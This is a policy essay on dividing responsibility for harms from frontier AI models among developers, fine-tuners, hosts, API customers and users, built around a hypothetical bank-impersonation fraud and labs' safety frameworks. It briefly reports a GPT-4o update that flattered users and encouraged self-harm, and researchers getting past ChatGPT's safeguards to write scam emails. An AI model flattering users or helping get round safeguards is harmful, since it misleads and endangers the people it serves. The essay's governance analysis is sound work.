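# Who is responsible for harm from frontier AI models: developers, fine-tuners, API customers and users

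## Who stands between a trained model and a harm?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, able to draft letters, write software and answer questions in law or medicine. The company that trains one seldom deals with everyone who uses it. Other firms adapt the model, rent it out or build products on it, and their customers use those products in ways the model's developer never planned. If someone is then harmed, several parties have contributed to the harm. Safety policies, contracts, regulation and the courts each divide responsibility among those parties differently.

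Responsibility can be hard to assign, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer trains a model and sells online access to it. Months later it also publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run the model. A second firm trains the model further on bank correspondence so that it writes like a customer-service department. A third company builds a writing assistant on that version and sells subscriptions to small businesses. One subscriber uses the assistant to write to pensioners, posing as their bank, and some of them send him their savings.

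Each step has real counterparts. The Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then widened access, and finally published the full weights, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. As for the fraud, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) described researchers who had got round ChatGPT's controls and had it write personalised scam emails.

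### The parties

The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, focuses on developers because they know the most about a model's design and baseline abilities and control how others first get access.

A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of its own examples, to adapt it to one kind of work. EU guidance calls fine-tuners "downstream modifiers."

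A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs models on its own computers and relays requests and answers. A weight host, such as Hugging Face, stores the files of published models for others to download.

An API customer is a business whose software sends requests to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API). It usually builds the model into a product with its own instructions, filters and brand. A deployer is the organisation that puts the finished system to use. The API customer and the deployer are often the same firm, but a shop that subscribes to the writing assistant is a deployer but not an API customer.

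The end user gives the system its instructions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "recipient" for the other person whom the output reaches. The pensioners are recipients. They had no part in producing the letters and have no contract with any of the firms involved.

The vocabulary is not settled. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model to a particular use, whereas the EU AI Act uses it for the party using the system. Under the Act, a deployer that changes the system enough can become a "provider", which has heavier duties.

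The names also describe roles, and one firm can play several. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) charts the links among about 9,700 organisations, using automated searches of more than 13,000 public documents. OpenAI appears as a research lab, a supplier of models to other firms and the operator of its own chatbot, so whether it is responsible for a harm depends on which role is in question. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the big model companies, so it probably understates how many small firms sit further down the chain.

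### How the model reaches other people

The simplest case is the developer's own app, where the developer runs the model, writes the standing instructions for each conversation, and deals with the user directly.

When a model is offered through an API, the developer or a cloud host still runs it, but the API customer decides who may use the product and what they see. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, where the adapted model stays. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats this fine-tuning as joint production, in which the developer supplies the base model and computing power, and the downstream firm supplies specialised data and expertise.

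Once a developer releases a model's weights for download, it cannot recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of models with downloadable weights. It notes that most such models are "open-weight" rather than fully open source, because the developer keeps other parts, such as the training code, private.

Four practical powers decide what anyone can do about a harm: seeing the use, blocking a request, withdrawing the model and repairing it.

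| Route | Who can see the use | Who can block a request | Who can withdraw the model | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, for all users at once |
| API | The API customer, within its own product; the developer or cloud host, as far as the contract allows | The developer or cloud host, and the API customer through its own filters | The developer or cloud host; the API customer can drop it from its product | The developer repairs the model; the API customer repairs its own instructions and filters |
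| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | As for an API; the developer can also check the training examples | As for an API | The developer, for both the original and the adapted version | The developer repairs the original; the adapted version may need fresh training with the fine-tuner's data |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, for copies already made; a weight host can only stop new downloads from its site | Whoever runs the copy; the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it |

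The last row differs most from the others. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model, including limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse and shutting the model down, and notes that the developer loses each of these powers over a copy once someone downloads it. A developer can ship filters with the weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off.

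A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one whose weights it has published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not take back because it had published the weights. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Access to a hosted model can also end overnight. Anthropic cut off access to its Mythos-class models on the evening of 12 June 2026 and restored one of them, Claude Fable 5, on 1 July (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*). Businesses that had built on those models could only wait or switch to others.

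Tse and colleagues point out that a company that hosts a model can roll out a fix to everyone, while a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream firms choose to install it.

Open-weight models can also be served through an API. The largest ones take more computing power and skill to run than most firms have, so a business may well rent one from a cloud host. The host can then monitor and block use of the model, although it had no part in training it or deciding to publish it.

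A developer's ability to see how its model is used is the hardest of the four powers to generalize about, because it depends on whose computers run the model and on the contract terms. AWS rents out other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the developers of those models cannot access the accounts where AWS runs them. Some developers require human review of how customers use their models, but AWS's *Data retention* page states that AWS does the reviewing and does not pass the content on.

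In June 2026, Anthropic set a rule that prompts and answers for its most capable models must be kept for at least 30 days on every platform, including cloud hosts. Business customers objected. By September the company was dropping the rule for eligible customers, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. On Bedrock, that exemption runs until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, still without sharing it with the developer. In the fraud case, the developer might therefore never see any of the letters, even though it could withdraw the model from the service running it.

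### Who knows what

Knowledge matters as well as control. Reed and colleagues argue that developers know their models' limits and typical failures but not how people will use them. The firms that adapt the models work closer to where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically able. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about the defects a developer found in testing.

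Firms could share some of this knowledge but don't. Reed and colleagues say the most likely reason is commercial confidentiality. In other cases a firm doesn't realise it has created a risk, so it can't warn anyone. A risk may also arise only from the combination of what two firms have done. For example, a developer's model might write in any institution's voice when the request looks routine, while the company selling the assistant doesn't check anyone's identity. Each firm might consider the fact it knows tolerable, but together the two would make it easier for a fraudster to impersonate an institution.

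This limits what a developer can establish by testing a model on its own. NIST notes that serious misuse usually takes a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier, and that criminals may already have better tools, so its draft counts only marginal risk, the part that a model adds. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that no test of a model in isolation can adequately reveal concrete harms, because those depend on the application and the people around it. That seems right for particular harms but too strong for general kinds of harm. Any developer could foresee fraud, even though none could foresee this subscriber and these pensioners, and Brown quotes a March 2023 warning in which the US Federal Trade Commission told businesses to consider fraud at the design stage.

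The opposite remedy, leaving risk to whoever is closest to the user, also has problems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that software suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end users, which works badly when those users lack practical control. Some faults are also better fixed in the model itself. For example, changing the model once so that it doesn't reproduce sensitive training data is more reliable than having every business that builds on it patch the problem separately.

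Brown's paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was an early attempt to turn these observations into a rule for regulators. He used seven typical supply chains from the Centre for European Policy Studies, ranging from a company that builds everything in-house to one that buys another firm's code and trains its own model with it. For each, he asked who could most easily spot a risk and who could best fix it. He concluded that those with more control over a model's design and use should bear more responsibility, and warned that small companies selling to the public would often lack the power or access to fix what they found. He also cited interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged harms but nearly always thought addressing them was somebody else's job.

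The rule has held up fairly well, with two complications. Brown assumed that a developer offering a model through an API could monitor its customers' use, but the Bedrock arrangements show that a developer can retain the power to withdraw a model without being able to monitor its use. The rule is also awkward for published weights, because if responsibility shrinks with control, a developer could shed responsibility by giving control away. One reply is that publishing the weights is itself an exercise of control, the last and largest one the developer has, so the developer should answer for that decision even if it cannot answer for each later use.

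### What "responsible" can mean

When people ask which of these parties is responsible, they may be using the word in any of four senses, and a party can be responsible in one sense but not the others.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a party makes by choice. Labs' safety frameworks for handling severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, consist largely of such promises. The usual penalty for breaking one is a loss of trust.

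A regulatory duty comes from a statute or a public authority, and a company can breach it without hurting anyone, for example by skipping a compulsory risk assessment.

Liability to pay arises when a court orders compensation for a harm, and it need not follow fault closely. Wang and colleagues explain that product liability law can hold every party in the chain of sale liable to the injured person and leave those parties to settle who finally pays.

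Moral blame depends on what a party knew, what it could have done and what it meant to do. Reed and colleagues argue that this responsibility is spread along the supply chain among parties who may be hard to identify. They object to rules that hold one party responsible for everything, since that party would then answer for things it neither knew about nor controlled. Wang and colleagues are less concerned about how widely responsibility is spread, because they think oversight can work as long as someone is ultimately liable. The two positions are compatible because a liability rule can compensate the victim even if it doesn't accurately reflect who deserves blame.

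In the fraud case, the four diverge. The subscriber deserves most of the blame and owes the pensioners their money, but he may have spent it or vanished. The company that sold the assistant may have met every duty its regulator set and still face a claim. The developer may have promised to watch its API for fraud and done so, but the letters came from a downloaded copy, which the promise didn't cover. The fine-tuner, which had made no promise, may have unknowingly weakened the model's tendency to refuse suspicious requests, which can happen even with harmless training data.

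Settling these questions takes evidence. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, define accountability as going beyond liability to require that a party explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. They match each party with the records that make this possible: a developer's evaluation reports, a fine-tuner's training records, an application builder's logs, and the audit trail of the organisation using the application. With a hosted model, the developer or the cloud host may hold a second copy of the exchanges. If the company ran the assistant on downloaded weights and kept no logs, the pensioners' lawyers would have to work from the letters alone.

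## How does a safety claim change with the point at which harm is counted?

A developer can truthfully claim to block 99% of fraud attempts on its own API even if people have used the model it trained to commit hundreds of frauds. In the bank-letter case, people reached the same model through an API, a fine-tuned writing assistant and downloaded weights, but the 99% covers only the API. How reassuring the figure is depends on the accounting boundary, which separates harms that count against a given party from those that don't.

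### Adding up the harm

To estimate the expected harm from a model, multiply three quantities for each route by which people reach it, then add up the routes:

harm = attempts × share not blocked × damage per success, summed over access routes

Total harm is H = Σ aᵣ(1 − bᵣ)dᵣ, where aᵣ is the number of attempts on route r, bᵣ is the share that safeguards block, and dᵣ is the average damage when an attempt gets through. Each try at using the model for a fraud counts as one attempt.

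The numbers in this table are invented. Every successful fraud is assumed to do the same damage, so the routes can be compared by counting successes.

| Route | Attempts | Share blocked | Successes | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 10,000 | 99% | 100 | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuned product | 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 25% |
| Altered open weights | 500 | 0% | 500 | 62.5% |
| All routes | 11,500 | 93% | 800 | 100% |

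The claim "We block 99% of fraud attempts" is true of the API, which accounts for 100 of the 800 frauds. Across all three routes, the block rate is 93%. Even that figure is misleading, because 87% of the attempts go through the API and raise the average. The altered open-weight copies receive about 4% of the attempts but produce most of the fraud.

The block rate across all routes can also improve while the harm gets worse. If attempts on the API doubled to 20,000 and the filters still stopped 99% of them, that rate would rise from 93% to 96%, but frauds would rise from 800 to 900.

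The routes also affect each other. The API blocked 9,900 attempts, and some of the people who made them will try elsewhere. If one in twenty of these attempts moved to a downloaded copy with no safeguards, there would be 495 more frauds, but the developer's API figure would still be 99%.

A safety claim also depends on what counts as one attempt. A filter that stops 99% of requests stops a smaller share of fraudsters, because they can keep trying. Someone who sends 100 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real requests aren't independent, since a person who finds wording that works can use it again.

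The least realistic assumption is that every fraud does equal damage. If the API served a newer model, and each fraud committed with it took ten times as much money, the API would still account for 12.5% of the frauds but about 59% of the losses. A developer would then have good reason to work on the API first.

Developers can count requests and refusals on their own API, but nobody counts attempts on private copies of a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building numerical risk models and applies them to cyberattacks. An advantage of numerical predictions is that they can be checked against events. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage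 and yearly estimates of real losses show no change, the forecasters know they have something to fix. For fraud, that check would be more useful if banks or police recorded which kind of access the fraudster had, because the letters alone seldom reveal it.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk is the expected harm in which it plays a part, whatever other models exist, so it includes all 800 frauds. Marginal risk is the expected harm that a release adds to what would have happened without it. If 90% of the 500 open-weight frauds would have happened anyway with another model, the absolute figure for the open weights is still 500, but the marginal figure is 50.

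A good reason to use marginal risk is that it is generally easier to measure, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so their absolute probability is hard to estimate, but a comparison can be informative even when both totals are uncertain.

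The idea of marginal risk became prominent in the dispute over open models through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. In one of the paper's examples, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. A study that tests only the model therefore cannot show how much risk the model adds.

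Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies could not, on their own, demonstrate an increase in risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

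They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, the models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, and there was already clear evidence of victims. Their conclusion about software vulnerabilities was about the models of early 2024. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically, so the conclusion is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.

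Kapoor and colleagues did not present the framework as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only risks that someone has already identified.

### Marginal to what?

A marginal figure means little until its author names the baseline. For the 500 frauds committed with altered open weights, several baselines are plausible:

- If the alternative is a world in which the fraudsters have no model and could not have managed without one, the release added 500 frauds.
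- If the alternative is that the developer offers only its API, and all 500 attempts go there, 1% get through. That makes 5 frauds, so the release added 495.
- If a comparable open model from another developer is available, and 90% of the frauds would have gone ahead with it, the release added 50.

All three figures describe the same release, and a developer could publish any of them without lying.

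Developers choose different baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about specifying which they mean. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar choice in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), between fixed historical standards and assessments of what a model adds to the existing ecosystem. Fixed standards offer consistency, but the Forum notes that they could hold back a developer's work.

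The post-AI baseline creates the most trouble. Suppose two developers publish equivalent models. If either had held back, the fraudsters would have used the other's model, and all 500 frauds would still have happened. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even though the 500 frauds happened. Their arithmetic is correct, but neither has worked out what would follow if both had held back.

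A series of releases can have a similar effect. Suppose each new model adds 5% to the total risk left by its predecessors, and every developer considers that increase acceptable. After twenty releases, the total is more than two and a half times its original level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth and is especially critical of developers who justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one. Published weights stay in circulation even if the comparison turns out wrong.

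The blunter critics think marginal risk is an excuse. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* describes it as one more reason to keep building dangerous systems. These critics worry that a project can seem to add little risk because the existing risk is already high. If three independent projects each carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, the first would add 80 percentage points to the total risk, the second 16 and the third 3.2. The third project's developers could call their contribution small even though the combined risk was above 99%. One objection to such calculations, raised in the discussion of the post, is that the risks are not independent, because the projects use similar technology.

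Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk in general but object to using competitors' models as the baseline, which at least six companies' safety frameworks allowed in some form by October 2025. They point out that when a less safe model is already available, weakening another model's safeguards leaves total misuse unchanged only if attackers know the less safe model exists, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using the two together. Some fraudsters may know only the most famous model, so weakening its safeguards can add frauds. The case for this baseline fails more clearly for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, because the number of people hurt is likely to grow with the number of users.

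They also compare AI with transport. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers. Under a post-AI baseline, however, a new model may only have to be as safe as the most dangerous model on offer, rather than as safe as good existing systems.

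Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. A regulator considering whether to block one release needs to know that this would prevent 50 frauds, not 500. But a low marginal figure does not show whether the model is safe or whether the total harm is tolerable. A developer that publishes a marginal figure should also publish the absolute figure and name the baseline. It should also expect the marginal figure to go out of date. Tse and colleagues say that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm an open-weight model could cause later, and they want developers to test again after any material change, such as a change to the model's tools or how it is released.

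### Many hands

The two developers are an example of an older problem, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson argued for judging each official's own contribution. Ignorance or compulsion might excuse an official, but the mere fact that others were involved would not. He found two common alternatives unsatisfactory. Blaming whoever is at the top may mean blaming someone who didn't know what was happening or couldn't stop it, and blaming the organisation as a whole can leave no individual answerable for anything.

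The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, listing it as the first of four barriers to accountability. Software was already the work of large teams and several companies, so when a program hurt someone, often no single person's mistake explained the harm. The other barriers were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and claiming ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

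Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that trained models make this worse because they combine many people's contributions in one object. A model's behaviour reflects the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it. When it fails, people see only the model, and commentators say that it "went rogue". Singhal would hold the people and institutions behind it to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. Without that qualification, responsibility would extend to millions of people who had no idea their writing was in the training data.

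In the bank-letter case, the firms are more likely to blame each other than to blame the model alone. Thompson's officials worked for one government, in which a minister or a parliamentary committee could order them to explain their actions. The developer, the fine-tuner and the company selling the writing assistant are connected only by contracts, and a fine-tuner that downloaded published weights may never have been in contact with the developer.

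There are several ways to divide a harm among the people who contributed to it, and four of them give quite different answers for the same frauds.

### Marginal contribution

Under this rule, each party answers for the harm that would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 500 open-weight frauds, the alternative was an equivalent model from a second developer. The first developer, whose model the fraudsters used, is responsible for the 50 frauds that only its model made possible. The second developer is responsible for none, since all 500 would have happened without its model, so neither developer is responsible for the other 450.

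The rule counts too little harm when contributors could have replaced each other, but too much when each was indispensable, as with parties in the same supply chain. Suppose the fraud against the pensioners needed the developer's model, the bank style added by the fine-tuner, the company's product and the subscriber's deceit. The rule then makes each of the four parties responsible for all of the fraud, so their shares add up to 400%.

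The undercounting is the more serious fault, because it leaves no one responsible when several parties behave badly at once. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator can say that its own precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

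A defender of the rule can reply that the two developers should be tested together, not one at a time. If neither had published a model, none of the 500 frauds would have happened, so their joint marginal contribution was 500. That seems right, and it means the rule can still measure what a group has done. But it doesn't help us divide the 500 frauds between the two developers.

### Degree of responsibility

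In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that accounts for overlapping causes. A person's degree of responsibility is zero if they did not cause the outcome and 1/(k + 1) if they did, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for their action to be decisive.

In their main example, a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Each of the six supporters is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0 instead, five other voters would have to change sides before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

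For 450 of the frauds, either developer's release was enough to put a capable model within reach. One change, the second developer withholding its model, would make the first developer's release decisive, so k is 1 and each developer has a degree of one half. The first developer was already decisive for the other 50 frauds, so its degree for those is 1. The degrees add up to 275 frauds for the first developer and 225 for the second, which accounts for all 500.

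The total depends on how the analyst describes the harm. If the outcome is "the fraudster had a capable model available", both releases caused it. If the outcome is "the fraudster wrote this letter with the first developer's model", the second developer did not cause it and has a degree of responsibility of zero. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's degree of responsibility is zero, and Suzy's is either 1/2 or 1, depending on which alternative situations the analyst allows.

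The degrees of responsibility also need not add up to one. The five asbestos mines would each have a degree of 1/4, for a total of 5/4, because three of the others would have had to protect the worker before any one mine was decisive. If all four parties in the bank-letter supply chain were indispensable, each has a degree of 1. Halpern (2014) later reviewed this work in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, where he called it "admittedly a naive definition" and discussed variants that use weights or make the degree fall more steeply as k grows.

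Regulators should be most concerned that a developer's degree of responsibility would shrink each time a rival released an equivalent model, even though the developer's own conduct had not changed. With ten equivalent models on the market, each developer's degree would be one tenth.

A low degree of responsibility means there are many substitutes. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check whether a computer system can survive failures. If three components each have a degree of 1/3, the system still works after any two of them fail. Likewise, with ten equivalent models available, the fraud would continue even if nine developers withdrew theirs. A degree of one tenth is therefore a reason to deal with all ten developers together, but it isn't evidence that any of them behaved well.

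Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose that the first developer, before publishing, thought there was an even chance that a rival would publish an equivalent model. For a fraud that could use either model, the developer's degree of responsibility is ½ if the rival publishes and 1 if it doesn't, so its degree of blame is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. In court, what the developer should have believed may matter more. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who didn't know about a drug's side effects but could have read about them. They leave out intentions and the other actions open to a person, both of which matter for moral judgement.

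Halpern describes a legal doctrine under which someone who negligently spills petrol may not count as a cause of the fire if another person deliberately throws a cigarette into it. By analogy, the subscriber's deliberate fraud could remove the responsibility of everyone before him. But the doctrine depends on the later act being abnormal, and in Halpern's account, how normal an act is depends partly on how often it happens. Fraud is hardly abnormal for a developer that already sees thousands of attempts on its API.

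### Control and knowledge

A different approach is to assign tasks instead of fractions. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley. It assigns a task to any organisation that has enough information, capability or opportunity to act constructively on it, or substantially more of these than others in the supply chain.

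Under this approach, the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, identifies foreseeable misuse, takes precautions against it and tells others what they need to know. Firms that build products on the model examine the risks of their own use, ask the developer for missing information and report serious faults to it. A firm that fine-tunes the model should also consider the developer's guidance for any substantial change, because fine-tuning can add capabilities.

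In the running example, the developer is mainly responsible for the 100 frauds on the API, because it can improve the filters there. The firm that adapted and sold the fine-tuned product is mainly responsible for the 200 frauds committed through it, because it knows its customers and can test the altered version. The developer would share that responsibility if it had not disclosed a known weakness. For the 500 frauds with altered weights, the developer's responsibility was to act before it published the weights. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who plan to publish weights first release the model in stages.

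A rule that bases responsibility on knowledge can reward ignorance, because a company that keeps no logs and runs no tests could argue that it has little information and therefore little responsibility. Barrett and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. Their wording covers what an organisation reasonably believes it might have access to, as well as any opportunity to develop the ability to act, so a firm that could have tested its product cannot use its failure to test as an excuse. This works only if someone outside the firm can judge what the firm could have found out.

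Overlap is harder to deal with, because both the developer and the company selling the assistant may know enough to check for fraud, and each may assume that the other is doing it. For open models, Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the division of safety work between developers and users was unclear and lacked established norms. They recommended that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they are leaving to others. Such a statement would show a buyer what nobody had done yet, though it would not settle who ought to do it.

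### The cheapest way to prevent it

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi was more interested in who could have avoided an accident most cheaply than in who had caused it. If that party has to pay for accidents, it has a reason to prevent the ones that are worth preventing.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer could spend $1 million to raise the API's block rate from 99% to 99.5%, which would prevent 50 frauds at a cost of $20,000 each. The company selling the fine-tuned assistant could spend $300,000 on checking its subscribers' identities and raise its block rate from 80% to 95%, which would prevent 150 frauds at $2,000 each. If the average victim loses $5,000, only the identity checks are worth their cost, at least if money is all that matters.

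The party that can prevent harm most cheaply may be outside the AI supply chain. If banks could stop 400 of the 800 frauds by delaying unusual payments, at a total cost of $400,000, each fraud prevented would cost $1,000, whichever route the fraudster had used. Kapoor and colleagues similarly point out that existing filters can catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

The rule does not have to decide who is to blame, though it can seem unjust to banks that did nothing wrong. A law could require banks to delay suspicious payments and make fraudsters, or the companies that served them carelessly, pay for it. The same reasoning might also support telling the pensioners to telephone their bank before sending money. Each call would take only a few minutes, but the total time would include every customer's calls about genuine letters.

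A more practical objection is that courts are bad at this arithmetic. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff replied in 1972 that a court only has to decide which party is best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them and then act on that comparison. For the API, that is probably the developer, which has the traffic data and controls the filters.

Before publishing a model's weights, even a developer well placed to prevent harm needs to estimate how much of that harm would happen anyway, so that it can compare the cost of withholding the weights with the harm this would prevent. Suppose withholding them would cost the developer and its legitimate users $5 million. If that prevented all 500 frauds, the cost would be $10,000 per fraud prevented, but if 450 of the fraudsters switched to another model, it would rise to $100,000. The developer would then look like a poor choice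 to bear the cost, and so would every other developer with an equivalent model, unless a court or regulator considered them together.

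## Which risks do the labs' own safety frameworks count?

The leading labs' safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, so none of the 800 frauds in the earlier example would count under them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of what it covers, whereas 800 frauds at $5,000 each come to $4 million. Anthropic deals with lesser harms through other documents, such as its Usage Policy.

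A lab can therefore find a model acceptable under its framework even while people are losing their savings because of it. This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes "acceptable under our framework" a narrower claim than it sounds. How narrow it is depends on the lab and the date. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and OpenAI announced changes to its main framework in August 2026.

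### How bad the harm has to be

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold. It includes foreseeable and material risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. xAI's framework of August 2025 set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but counted only harm from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

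The words "single incident" may matter more than the figures. If fraudsters used a model to take $5,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total would be $1 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. A cyberattack that cost one bank slightly more than $1 billion would cross it. OpenAI's wording does not require it to count the frauds as severe harm, but it could choose to, because it gives the figures only as an example.

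The labs also differ on which kinds of catastrophe they look for. OpenAI's 2026 document has four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI grades on three tiers.

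OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows how quickly such lists change. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Thirteen months later, it included manipulation again in the document it wrote for regulators, most likely because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess. OpenAI has not yet set any tiers for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing a model beforehand. That may well be true of hosted models, but OpenAI can't monitor models that people download.

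### How much the model has to contribute

Few catastrophes would be caused by a model alone, so a framework needs a rule for how much the model must contribute for a risk to count. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set its highest threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Meta has since replaced those words with "substantially contribute".

Suppose five experienced hackers want to shut down a regional power grid. With existing tools, they would need eight months and help from two hard-to-find specialists. A new model lets them do it in six weeks without the specialists. The group could have managed without the model, so the model hasn't uniquely enabled the attack. But it has made the attack much more likely, so it counts under the new wording.

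"Uniquely enable" resembles the but-for test and has the same flaw. If two equivalent models are available, the grid attack might count against neither. The newer wording covers that case, although somebody still has to decide what is substantial. The change is also smaller than it looks, because the 2025 framework had a lower tier for models that gave significant help without making an attack possible, and Meta committed not to release those until it had reduced the risk.

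OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with substitutes by using the kind of fixed historical baseline described earlier, so a rival's release in 2026 can't lower the risk they measure. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers models that can stand in for scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. It suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

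Crossing a threshold, however, only establishes that a lab has a risk to deal with. The lab considers its rivals again when it decides what to do next.

### Which models count, and from what moment

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly released Anthropic model. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks than their predecessors, either through misalignment in high-stakes settings or by automating research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies. If the company determines between reports that it is using such a model internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

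The policy does not require developers to include an unreleased model just because it is very good at helping people make weapons. This makes some sense because outsiders cannot use a model that the company keeps to itself unless they steal it. But the same policy tells developers to guard against theft.

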